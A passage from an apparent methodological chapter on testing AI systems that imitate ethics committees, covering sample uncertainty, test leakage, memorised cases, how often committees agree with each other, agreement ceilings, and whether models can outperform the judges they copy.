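The uncertainty is much greater for a single type of case. By the same method, METHAD's 60 per cent on nine disputes over futile treatment has an interval of about 30 to 84 per cent, and its 92 per cent on eleven refusals has an interval of about 64 to 99 per cent. The intervals overlap, so we can't safely conclude that METHAD handles refusals better than futile treatment. Narrowing the overall interval to five points either way would take close to 300 held-out cases.

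This creates a problem for reporting each decision separately, because rare decisions have few cases. The first invented system identified 6 of 20 refusals, or 30 per cent, with an interval from about 15 to 52 per cent. A tester can improve the estimate by adding refusals from earlier years. But the test set then no longer has the committee's usual mix of decisions, so the overall agreement rate and kappa don't describe its ordinary workload, and the tester should either reweight them or leave them out.

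Language models add another kind of variation, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different days. In the tumour-board study, GPT-4o's later answers differed from its first answer 30 per cent of the time on average, and Gemini 3 Pro's differed 13 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the board in 49 per cent of cases on its first run, but in 66 per cent when Jo and colleagues used each model's most frequent answer and left out ties. With that method, Gemini 3 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the model with the highest agreement. A tester should run the system several times and decide in advance which answer will count. If users will ask only once, the fair figure is probably the average over single runs.

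The mix of cases also affects the result. In 17 of the 107 cases, all four models disagreed with the board on the first run. This never happened in the 31 cases where surgeons judged that the tumour could not be removed, presumably because surgery was hardly an option. The same models would have agreed with the board more often at a hospital with more of these patients.

### Tuning on the test cases

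Leakage means that information about the test answers reaches the system before or during the test. This often happens through the people building the system, who run it on the test cases, see which answers are wrong, change something and run it again. Doing this fits the system to the test cases even if it never trained on them.

A study at the Mayo Clinic shows how large the effect might be. For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025), Mugu, Carr and colleagues wrote 44 hypothetical yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses help from the ambulance crew his wife has called. Five physicians answered every case, and their majority answer became the label. Three language models from 2024 then answered the same cases: GPT-4o (through ChatGPT), Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.1 70b.

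Next, the researchers revised their prompts to bring the models closer to the physicians, and stopped when they could not reduce the number of differing answers any further. They measured the improvement on the same 44 cases:

| Model | Matches before | Matches after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 39 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 38 | 0 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70b | 26 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

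LLaMA's 40 matches out of 44 give an agreement rate of 91 per cent, the same as in the invented example of the 200 applications. But its kappa is 0.82 rather than 0.36, because yes and no were much more evenly balanced, so far less agreement would be expected by chance.

Some of the improvement might not carry over to new cases, because it could come from luck in choosing prompts. If 20 prompts would each match the physicians 60 per cent of the time in the long run, with unrelated errors, the best of them on 44 cases would be expected to match about 32, or nearly 74 per cent, without being any better than the rest. That kind of luck can't explain 40 matches, but rewriting the questions might explain them.

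In an example from Mugu and colleagues, Rachel, aged 9, breaks her elbow at school and a teacher takes her to hospital. She needs surgery, but it isn't an emergency. When the researchers asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini's answer was yes, because the operation was in her interest. They then used ChatGPT to refine the question to whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority to proceed". Gemini's answer was now no, because her parents had to consent. The new wording is clearer than the original, which was arguably ambiguous, but it also mentions consent, the issue that decides the case. Hospital staff would have to spot that issue themselves before they could write such a question, and by then they might not need the model.

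So the study supports only the claim that people who know the desired answers can get older models to give most of them. It can't show how well the revised prompts would work on new cases, because Mugu and colleagues report no such test. The usual way to test this is to divide the cases into three groups: one for training, one for trying out changes, and one that nobody uses until the system is finished. If agreement is high in the second group but falls in the third, the builders have tuned the system to the cases they used to try out changes.

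The test cases may have had a small influence on METHAD's training, and so on its result. When Meier and colleagues compared its answers with the labels, they noticed that it had trouble with refusals, and they added altered cases to address this. The test cases would have influenced the training if some of them were among the cases where the problem was noticed.

### Answers in the training text

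A language model's training text can include the test cases and their answers, and the risk is obvious when the cases come from a casebook. Mugu and colleagues adapted some of their cases from *100 Cases in Clinical Ethics and Law*, a textbook by Johnston and Bradbury that was also one of METHAD's sources. METHAD received only numbers as input, so it could not have learned the answers from the book's text. A newer language model may have been trained on the book, so a high score on METHAD's cases would be suspect. The risk was smaller in the Mayo study because the labels came from the physicians rather than the book, and the models' first answers matched only 50 to 61 per cent of those labels.

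Court rulings provide clearer evidence. Raina and colleagues found in early experiments that models had memorised cases, especially famous ones, so they used only judgments published from April 2025 onwards. But GPT-5.4's training text ran to the end of August 2025, so it could have included roughly half of the 30 cases they collected. Testers can avoid this by using older models on cases published after those models' training text ends, but then the results describe models that few people still use.

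*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to forecast a 2018 appeal, *Hargress v. SSA*, as if the court had not yet ruled. With one prompting method, the model supported its forecast with five claims, all of which described the court's decision. It gave a probability of 0, which was exactly right, while methods that kept to the record from before the ruling gave 0.15. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the forecast that relied on the decision itself. *Hargress* is an extreme case. Legal forecasts showed less leakage of later information on average than the paper's other tasks, because models could usually base them on precedent and procedural history.

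A tester can look for memorised answers by comparing agreement on cases published before and after the model's training cutoff. The tester can also change one fact at a time in a published case. If a change should reverse the decision but the model still gives the published answer, it may be recalling the case.

Confidential committee files are unlikely to be in any public model's training text, but a system built on a board's own files may still have access to the test answers. The design that Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose includes a searchable store of past decisions. Unless the tester removes every test case from that store, the system can look up the decision letter. The tester also has to remove resubmissions and amended versions of the same application. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, a study of employment claims, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026)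 took a similar precaution by keeping all claims from one judgment on the same side of the split between training and testing.

### Summaries written after the decision

A case description can also reveal the committee's decision if somebody wrote it afterwards. Suppose a committee advised the team not to transfuse Mrs Genericson. A summary written the next day might state that she "clearly refused blood after a full explanation". Had the committee advised a transfusion, the same writer might have written that she "refused blood while in distress and with a head injury". Both descriptions are accurate, and a program could use the difference in wording to predict the decision without learning anything about refusals.

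Most researchers who predict court judgments take the facts from the published judgment, remove the verdict and have a program predict it. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) object that those facts don't exist in that form until the court has ruled. The two sides usually dispute what happened, so the judges decide which account to accept and then write down the facts that matter for their ruling. Of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed, only 12 used data suitable for predicting a decision in advance.

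An earlier experiment measured the difference. The European Court of Human Rights often sends the government concerned a summary of the complaint, sometimes years before it rules. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, trained three kinds of model on these early summaries, and trained them again on the facts sections of the final judgments in the same cases. They always tested on a later year than the ones they trained on. The percentages below are for the best of the three models each time:

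| Year of the test cases | Number of cases | Always "violation" | Using facts from the judgment | Using the earlier summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 519 | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| 2019 | 540 | 58% | 92% | 67% |
| 2020 | 509 | 67% | 62% | 65% |

For 2019, the system was only nine points better than a constant answer when it had to work from a document that existed before the ruling, although it had looked close to solving the problem when it used the judgment text. For 2020, both versions did worse than always answering "violation", and the judgment text no longer gave an advantage. Medvedeva and colleagues found no explanation in the length of the cases, the vocabulary or the mix of countries. The judgment text gave a clear advantage in each year from 2016 to 2019, so 2020 is probably the exception. Still, anyone who had tested on 2020 alone would have seen no sign of leakage.

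Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the facts in the judgment also reflect the government's reply and the court's investigation. A program working from the early summary therefore loses some legitimate information as well as the hints. Medvedeva and colleagues shortened the judgment facts to about the length of the summaries and found little change in the one kind of model they tried, which makes length an unlikely explanation. But a short text can still contain both sides of a dispute, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from hints and how much from better information.

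Watson and colleagues tried to separate them by looking at the wording. They used summaries of 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal judgments. The summaries were supposed to leave out the outcome, but human readers marked about a quarter of the test claims as revealing something about it. The researchers then had a language model, DeepSeek, pick out which of the 5,000 three-word phrases used by their program seemed to reveal the result. It picked 200, including "respondents failed to". A program given only those 200 phrases predicted outcomes better than doctoral students specialising in employment law who had read the summaries.

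When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and retrained the program, it did almost as well as before. They conclude that judgments written after the fact are still usable if researchers check them for leaks. That seems too hopeful, partly because the list of phrases was rough. On a sample of 30 phrases, DeepSeek and a law professor agreed only 53 per cent of the time about which ones leaked, while the professor and a doctoral candidate agreed 73 per cent of the time. Deleting phrases also can't restore facts that a judge left out because they didn't matter to the ruling. The program may have stayed accurate because it had learned something real about employment claims, or because plenty of hints remained.

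Ethics records have the same weakness. A casebook author usually knows the preferred solution while writing up the case, and whoever writes the minutes of a meeting knows how it ended. For a research ethics committee, the safest input is the application as the researchers first submitted it. Clinical cases are harder, because the first full account of a patient's situation may be the consultation note, which also contains the advice. Jo and colleagues solved this well in the tumour-board study by building their summaries from the referral papers that staff had prepared before each meeting, changing the layout but not the clinical content. A hospital that wants to test a system on its own ethics cases could start saving a dated copy of each original request for advice before the committee meets.

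## How often committees agree with one another

To judge how well a system reproduces a committee's decisions, a tester needs to know how often committees agree with one another on the same kind of case. A system that agrees with a committee on 75 per cent of cases looks poor if a second committee would agree with the first on 95 per cent of the same cases. If the second committee would also agree on only 75 per cent, the system predicts the first committee's decisions as well as another group of trained people would. A committee's record normally contains only one decision on each case, so somebody has to put the same cases to several committees to find out how often they agree.

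### The same application before several committees

Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006), in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, compared the three research ethics committees of one English health region. Over a year, all three reviewed the same 18 applications. One committee led each review and sent its decision to the applicant. The other two received the application as an unlabelled dummy among the real ones on their agenda, although members may sometimes have guessed which applications were dummies.

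All three committees made the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications. One application got three different answers: unfavourable, provisional, and outside the committee's remit. Kappa was 0.286, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to 0.73, so the data are consistent with anything from no agreement beyond chance to fairly strong agreement. Emma Angell, who administered the committees, chose the applications to cover different types of study and applicant, so they weren't a random sample.

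A tester compares a system with one committee at a time, so agreement between pairs of committees is a fairer benchmark than unanimity among three. Each application gives three pairs, or 54 in all, and 39 of those pairs (72 per cent) agree. To calculate kappa, Angell and colleagues grouped the only favourable decision with the provisional ones, which raises agreement to 41 pairs (76 per cent). Chance alone would produce about 66 per cent agreement.

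The committees gave a provisional opinion in 42 of their 54 decisions. A program that always answered "provisional" would have matched them 78 per cent of the time, more often than they matched one another. This is possible because the committees often disagreed about which applications to refuse.

The Health Research Authority runs larger comparisons, called Shared Ethical Debates. It sends a real, already reviewed application to about 20 committees and compares their minutes. One of these exercises used the trial of Chinese herbal medicine that split fifteen committees. In the next, as Trace and Kolstoe report, 20 committees considered a study of "safer sleep boxes" for babies who sleep beside their parents. Five gave an unfavourable opinion because of concerns about safety or about including vulnerable mothers.

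Committees know when they are taking part in a Shared Ethical Debate, and they can't question the researchers. A separate "mystery shopper" exercise avoided both problems. A research team submitted a trial of feeding and blood transfusion in premature babies to 12 committees, which did not know that anyone would compare their decisions, and the team answered their questions. The trial would enrol babies unless their parents opted out.

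The last column of this table gives the share of all possible pairs of committees that made the same decision:

| Application | Decisions | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
| Safer sleep boxes | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |
| Premature babies, first response | 10 requests for a written response, 1 favourable, 1 unfavourable | 68% |
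| Premature babies, final opinion | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% |

These percentages describe how divided committees were over three particular studies, at least one of them contentious, so they don't show how often committees agree on the studies they ordinarily review. In the last two rows, agreement fell once the committees had to decide, because some committees with different views had first given the same answer, a request for more information. A tester who measures human agreement from first opinions can therefore overestimate how alike committees are.

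More than 20 Shared Ethical Debates have taken place. Broadly, the committees' final decisions have become more consistent over time, while the reasons in their minutes have continued to vary widely. The rise in consistency is hard to interpret because each exercise uses a different study, and an easier study would produce more agreement even if the committees had not changed.

The variation in reasons is easier to see. In the minutes on the herbal medicine trial, Trace and Kolstoe found 130 different themes, only eight of which came up in more than half of the committees. On average, such widely raised themes made up 23 per cent of a committee's themes for herbal medicine, 35 per cent for the sleep boxes and 32 per cent for the premature babies. The share was above half for only one committee in the three exercises. Some of this variation reflects how staff write minutes, and many of the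 rarer themes concerned the wording of information sheets and consent forms.

*Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) compares all 54 decision letters about the 18 applications in Angell's study. Informed consent was the most common concern, but the committees differed in the problems they identified and the remedies they recommended.

### Clinical cases

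Clinical ethics committees are harder to compare because they give advice in paragraphs. Researchers sent a written end-of-life case to every clinical ethics committee in Norway and asked each to handle it as they would a real one. All the committees emphasised good communication with the next of kin, but they differed in their conclusions, their interpretation of the medical facts and how they dealt with the possibility that the patient was suffering. Some also showed gaps in their knowledge of the law.

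A Japanese comparison found more agreement. Shimizu, Higa and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-facility comparative study of agreement contents on ethical issues*, gave two simulated cases to 12 hospitals with experience of ethics consultation. Many began by building a relationship with the patient and family, tried to find out what the patient wanted or would have wanted, and then discussed what to do. They emphasised preserving life and quality of life while the patient's wishes remained unclear. Shimizu and colleagues conclude that there was "a certain degree of similarity", with differences in detail.

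The Japanese and Norwegian committees judged different cases, and measured agreement depends on how answers are sorted into categories, as in the tumour-board study. These results therefore don't show that Japanese committees agree more than Norwegian ones. A tester has to use the same sorting rule when comparing two committees as when comparing a system with a committee, or the difference between the two rates may come from the sorting.

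### Committees that review animal research

The most discouraging result comes from committees that review experiments on animals. For *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001), 50 randomly selected American committees each submitted three protocols (detailed research plans) that they had recently reviewed. Each protocol then went to another committee in the sample for a second review. Across the 150 protocols, the two committees' approval decisions were statistically unrelated, and when one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it.

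The committees could still have agreed on most protocols by chance if they approved nearly everything, but knowing the first decision on a protocol didn't help predict the second. If that is right, there was no shared pattern for a system to learn, and it could do no better for an unfamiliar committee than to give the most common answer every time.

The second reviews tended to be harsher. Plous and Herzog acknowledged that this might explain part but not all of the result, according to the journal *Animal Welfare* (2001). That seems right, since a committee that was only stricter would still tend to refuse the worst protocols. Rice (2011), in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, blames local favouritism and writes that the home committees had approved almost everything. If so, there were few initial refusals to compare, and Plous and Herzog could easily have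 missed a weak relationship between the first and second reviews.

Detailed criteria may help committees agree. According to Varga's *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (2013), the reviewers in the study disagreed significantly on every aspect of the protocols except the animals' expected pain, the only one with detailed categories. Varga also describes a 1989 study in which Dresser gave four hypothetical protocols to 32 American committees. The committees generally agreed on the need to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to judge whether the research justified using animals at all. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) still describes reliability between committees in the same country as poor.

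### Physicians and language models

*Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues, 2024) compares agreement among physicians with agreement between physicians and language models. Three models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70b (all long since superseded), wrote 1,248 multiple-choice questions on medical ethics, which they were told to make ambiguous. Each model answered all the questions, and twelve physicians independently answered a random tenth of them.

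| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Physicians with one another | 55.9% |
| Physicians with language models | 57.9% |
| Language models with one another | 76.8% |

The models agreed with a typical physician about as often as another physician did, so 57.9 per cent looks like a failure only without the first row. The result doesn't carry over directly to committees, because their members discuss a case before they answer and real cases don't come with a list of options.

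Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models' higher agreement with one another could make them useful as consultants in ambiguous situations. This doesn't follow, because models that have learned from much the same text can be expected to give similar answers, whether or not the answers are good. The models also wrote all the questions, and the 76.8 per cent figure excludes only each model's answers to its own.

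Agreement among the models also depended heavily on the subject. It was 93 per cent on expert witnesses but 56 per cent on placebo controls. In cases like a Jehovah's Witness refusing blood, some answers were to respect the patient's decision and others were to seek outside intervention, such as a court order. All the models agreed on a question about confidentiality for adolescents who ask for advice about sexual health, but the physicians did not.

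### The agreement ceiling

If committees disagree with one another, no system can agree with all of them. The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement an ideal learner could reach given how much the committees vary, and a simple model gives an estimate of it.

Suppose each case has two possible answers, and one of them is the common verdict, the answer most committees would give. Each committee departs from the common verdict with probability e, independently of the others. Two committees agree if both give the common verdict, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both depart from it, which has probability e². Their agreement rate, A, is therefore:

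A = (1 − e)² + e²

An ideal learner always gives the common verdict, so it agrees with each committee at a rate of 1 − e. Solving the equation for 1 − e gives:

ceiling = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Suppose two committees depart from a shared standard independently and equally often. If they agree on 75 per cent of cases, each departs from the standard in about 15 per cent, so a system that had learned the standard perfectly could match either committee in at most about 85 per cent. Such a system would predict one committee's decisions better than the other committee does, because the other committee also departs from the standard.

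| Agreement between two committees | e | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.28 | 72% |
| 70% | 0.18 | 82% |
| 75% | 0.15 | 85% |
| 80% | 0.11 | 89% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 95% |

Angell's 72 per cent implies a ceiling of about 83 per cent, and her data allow a rough check. An ideal learner that gave the majority decision on every application would have matched 46 of the 54 decisions, or 85 per cent. (On the application with three different answers, it could match only one.) This figure is slightly high, because each committee's own decision helped to form the majority.

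Always answering "provisional" would have scored 78 per cent, only about seven points below the best achievable score. On 100 test cases, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Anyone who reports a system's score should also report the score for a constant answer and the best achievable score.

The model assumes that every case is equally likely to divide committees, which is clearly false. In an invented set of 100 cases, 50 are so easy that every committee gives the same answer, and 50 are so hard that each committee's answer is effectively random. Two committees would agree on the 50 easy cases and about 25 of the hard ones, so their agreement rate would again be 75 per cent. But an ideal learner could also match only about 25 of the hard cases, so the ceiling would be 75 per cent, not 85. The formula's figure is therefore an upper limit, and when committees agree 75 per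 cent of the time, the true ceiling for a system that knows only the common verdict is between 75 and 85 per cent. Putting some of the test cases to many committees would narrow the range by showing whether a few hard cases cause most of the disagreement. On the herbal medicine trial, for example, no single answer could have matched more than 9 of the 15 committees.

Suppose a system scores 93 per cent on 300 held-out cases from a committee that agrees with its neighbours on 75 per cent. If every decision is to approve or reject, and the committees depart from a common verdict independently and equally often, a system that had learned only that verdict would score about 85 per cent. A score of 93 per cent is too far above that to be luck. Information about the held-out cases may have leaked into the training data, or the system may have learned this committee's habits as well as the common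 verdict.

Committees appear to have habits. One of Angell's three committees gave five unfavourable decisions, while the others gave two each. In the trial with premature babies, all three committees that refused considered opt-out consent ethically invalid, and two of them thought it inappropriate for any randomised trial. A system trained on the files of either of those two could learn to predict a refusal whenever a trial proposed opt-out consent.

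A tester can separate the two explanations with new data. If the system keeps its high score on decisions made after it was finished, by a committee that hasn't seen its output, leakage is unlikely. If its score then drops when another committee decides the same cases, it has learned the first committee's habits. In the simple model, a perfect copy of one committee would agree with that committee on every case and with another on 75 per cent, while a system that had learned the common verdict would agree with each on 85 per cent.

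Even a system that had learned one committee's habits perfectly might not match all of its decisions, because the committee may decide the same case differently on another occasion. A tester could measure this inconsistency by adapting Angell's method and putting an old application back on the agenda as a dummy, preferably after members have had time to forget it.

### Is inconsistency a fault?

Researchers who need approval from several committees usually see disagreement between them as a problem. If one committee approves a study and another refuses it, the outcome depends on where the application went, and people in the same kind of study may get different protection. Some of the variation seems to have little to do with ethics. Rice cites a trial in Parkinson's disease for which local review cost more than $100,000. About three quarters of the changes to the consent form inserted standard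 institutional wording, and the protocol did not change in substance.

In a survey reported in *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, only 31 per cent of ethics committee members and 21 per cent of researchers wanted to keep a separate review at every site of a trial. Few wanted regional or national committees instead. The members' most popular alternative was a joint review, and the researchers' was one designated committee.

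American boards tend to defend their differences by saying they reflect the norms of their communities. *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk*, for example, describes a panel of review-board experts who disagreed about the risks of research that uses only existing data. One of them wrote that a conservative institution might see more than minimal risk in a database of sensitive, identifiable information, while others would consider the risk minimal. That judgment can determine whether researchers need each person's consent. Reasonable people can also weigh harms differently. In a Swedish study that Milford and colleagues describe, some members of animal ethics committees would accept the use of more animals if each suffered less, but about a third of those interviewed would not.

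Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* argues that variation between boards gives reasonable people a chance to discuss why they disagree and to move towards a public consensus. It proposes that boards routinely review one another's cases and open their decisions to public comment. Such reviews would also show how often boards agree with one another, a comparison that people testing a machine-learning system usually lack.

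Forcing committees to agree has a drawback. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* describes a dilemma that also arises in criminal sentencing. Decision-makers can follow a fixed procedure, which makes them consistent but excludes many morally relevant facts, or use discretion, which lets them consider those facts but makes their decisions inconsistent. A system like METHAD, with its twenty questions, is closer to a fixed procedure.

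Drawing on earlier work, Angell and colleagues say that differences in moral judgement may be unavoidable, acceptable or even desirable, but that differences caused by irrationality, carelessness or conflicts of interest should be reduced. The evidence includes both kinds. The objection to opt-out consent is a moral position that a committee can state and defend, while the gaps in legal knowledge among the Norwegian committees are mistakes. Local values are a weak explanation for Angell's results, because her three committees served the same region and worked under the same national guidance.

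Anyone building a system takes a side in this dispute, at least implicitly. Training on the pooled decisions of many committees reduces the effect of careless decisions, but overrides a minority that objects to opt-out consent on principle. Training on one committee's files preserves its principles along with any mistakes it makes regularly. Giving a committee its old cases again would help to show which differences are worth preserving, since a committee that refused on principle should refuse again, while a careless decision might well change. But a committee can also repeat a mistake, so someone would still have to examine its reasons.

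## What agreement implies about correctness

Committees that disagree can't all be right, but committees that agree may all be wrong. To work out what an agreement rate can reveal about correctness, assume for now that every case asks a yes-or-no question with a right answer, even if nobody knows what it is. (Whether moral questions have right answers at all is a separate dispute.)

### The cases that cancel out

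A system and a committee can each be right or wrong, which gives four groups of cases. The letters stand for shares of all the cases:

| | Committee right | Committee wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | a | b |
| System wrong | c | d |

The system's accuracy is a + b and the committee's is a + c. Subtracting the second from the first cancels a, and d was in neither sum:

system accuracy − committee accuracy = b − c

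The system's accuracy minus the committee's is b − c, where b is the share of cases in which the system departs from a wrong ruling and c is the share in which it departs from a right one. Cases where the two agree don't affect the difference. In the invented hospital with 100 held-out cases and 15 disagreements, a system that was right in 12 of the 15 would be 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points more accurate than the committee.

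If a system agrees with a committee on 90 per cent of cases, their accuracies can't differ by more than 10 percentage points, because they decide differently in only 10 per cent of cases. The agreement rate doesn't show how often each is right in those cases, so it doesn't show which is more accurate overall.

In another invented example, a committee is right in 80 of 100 cases and a system agrees with it on 90. The system's accuracy depends on where its ten departures fall:

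| Departures from wrong rulings | Departures from right rulings | Cases the system gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 | 5 | 80 |
| 2 | 8 | 74 |
| 0 | 10 | 70 |

The third row shows the expected result if the system's departures from the committee's rulings are unrelated to whether the committee was right. Four fifths of the rulings are correct, so about four fifths of the departures are from correct rulings. A system that adds random mistakes is therefore less accurate than the committee. To match the committee's accuracy, it must make half of its departures in the fifth of cases that the committee got wrong.

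Suppose a committee decides 100 cases and gets 20 of them wrong. A system that decided every case correctly would agree with the committee on only 80. A tester who ranked systems by agreement would place it below a system that agreed on 90, even though that second system could be right in at most 90 cases.

The range of possible accuracy is wider when agreement is lower. If 80 per cent of METHAD's labels were right (an invented figure), then with 75 per cent agreement its accuracy could be anywhere from 55 to 95 per cent.

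Doctors may also treat agreement in a single case as confirmation. In the example, the committee's advice is right 80 per cent of the time. When the system gives the same advice, that figure could be from 78 to 89 per cent, depending on the row of the table. In the third row it is 72 out of 90, or 80 per cent, so a surgeon who already has the committee's advice learns nothing more about whether it is right when the system agrees.

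### Can a copy be better than the original?

In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) doubt that a system like METHAD can be more accurate than the committees it imitates. They define an accurate decision as the one that best fits the relevant values and principles, given the weight each deserves in the case.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues compare METHAD with a program that detects lung cancer in scans. Radiologists had missed some of the cancers in early scans, but the program's builders labelled the scans with diagnoses confirmed by later information. The program could therefore learn signs of cancer that radiologists overlook. But Demaree-Cotton and colleagues argue that if METHAD's labels are only committees' verdicts, it can at best emulate committees.

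They accept that a system that copies a committee's decisions would still be useful when there is no time to convene the committee. They also expect METHAD's visible weights to help a committee explain its own decision, even when the committee rejects the system's advice.

The identity supports part of their objection. A perfect copy never departs from the committee's decisions, so b and c are both zero and the copy can't be more accurate than the committee. But trained systems aren't perfect copies, and one could be more accurate if it didn't reproduce the committee's occasional mistakes. Suppose a committee usually approves a certain kind of consent form but refuses one at the end of a long meeting, when the members are tired. A system that has learned the usual pattern will predict approval. The tester will record a disagreement, but if the usual pattern is right, the system has avoided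 the committee's mistake.

### Models of clinicians

Psychologists tested this idea decades ago in fields where they could check judgements against something else. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) examined the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the eleven scores from a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so Goldberg could score the ratings against those diagnoses.

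For each psychologist, he calculated the eleven weights that best reproduced that person's ratings when he multiplied each score by its weight and added the results. None of the 29 resulting models used the diagnoses. He then correlated each psychologist's ratings, and those of the matching model, with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The models did better than the psychologists they copied in 25 of the 29 comparisons. The typical model's correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist. When Goldberg built the models on a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79 per cent of the models still did better than their psychologists.

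A formula from earlier research explains where the gain comes from:

judge's correlation = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's correlation = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and G measures how closely the judge's weights match the weights in that sum. Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings, so it is 1 only if the judge applies the same weights every time. C measures any insight the judge has that a weighted sum can't express, such as recognising a telling combination of scores.

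For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was about 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model gained about 0.07 over the psychologist by applying the weights with perfect consistency and lost about 0.05 by discarding the extra insight, which left the small net gain that Goldberg found.

He also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so modelling could add little, and it still discarded the psychologists' insight. Ethics committee members discuss a case before deciding, which may likewise remove some individual lapses before a system is trained on the decision.

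### An admissions committee, and random weights

An admissions committee is closer to an ethics committee, since its members decide together what should happen. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes describes his 1971 study of one. The psychology department at the University of Oregon chose graduate students using their examination scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. In 1969, teaching staff rated the students who had entered from 1964 to 1967.

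The committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with these later ratings, and a model of the committee correlated 0.25. Because the committee's rating scale had changed, Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the committee's correlation. With so few students, a correlation of 0.19 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.24 to 0.56, so the gap between committee and model could easily be due to chance. The later ratings were also opinions from the same department, whose members may have shared the committee's tastes.

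Dawes first thought that such models work by extracting the valid principles behind a person's judgements and leaving out the effects of fatigue, headaches and boredom. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, quotes this explanation and adds: "I was wrong." He had asked an assistant to build models with random weights. The only expertise in them was the choice of inputs and the direction in which each one should count, so that higher grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. For each task, the assistant built 10,000 of these models. They did about as well as the models of the judges, and sometimes much better:

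| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing psychosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Predicting grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting staff ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Estimating the value of ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

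Models that gave every input the same weight did best of all. So a model can beat the judge it copies without learning anything subtle from the judge, since most of the gain could come from adding up sensible inputs the same way every time. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the details the doctors had recorded did.

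Dawes knew of one published exception. In a study by Libby, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74 per cent of the firms on average, and their models about 72 per cent. Goldberg then rescaled some financial ratios whose values were very unevenly distributed and rebuilt the models, and 72 per cent of the new models were more accurate than the officers they copied. The coding of the inputs can therefore determine whether a model is more accurate than the person it copies, which is a concern for any system that reduces a patient's history to twenty answers.

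If METHAD proved more accurate than committees, more of the credit might belong to its builders than to the committees' past decisions, because the builders chose its questions and the connections in its map. METHAD's trouble with refusals also shows how adding up weighted factors can go wrong. A refusal is supposed to outweigh any benefit, but only if the patient has capacity, and a plain weighted sum can't represent that condition. A simple model of a committee could therefore discard the committee's respect for refusals as noise.

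### Taking the most common answer

More recent experiments have found the same effect in language models and similar systems. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models to play chess by predicting the next move in records of human games, excluding every game with a player rated above a set limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the model with a limit of 1500 did no better than the best players in its data.

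The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model gives something other than its most likely answer. The models beat their sources only at low temperature, when they nearly always played the move they assigned the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues explain this as an implicit majority vote. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move in a position is often better than the one any single player would usually make.

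An invented example shows why temperature matters. Suppose 70 out of 100 committees would refuse a certain type of study, 30 would approve it, and refusing is right. A system that reproduces this mixture refuses 70 per cent of the time, so it is right 70 per cent of the time. A system that always gives the most common answer is right every time, but it would be wrong every time if approving were right. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, a system that exactly reproduces the mixture of its sources can't do better than the best of them.

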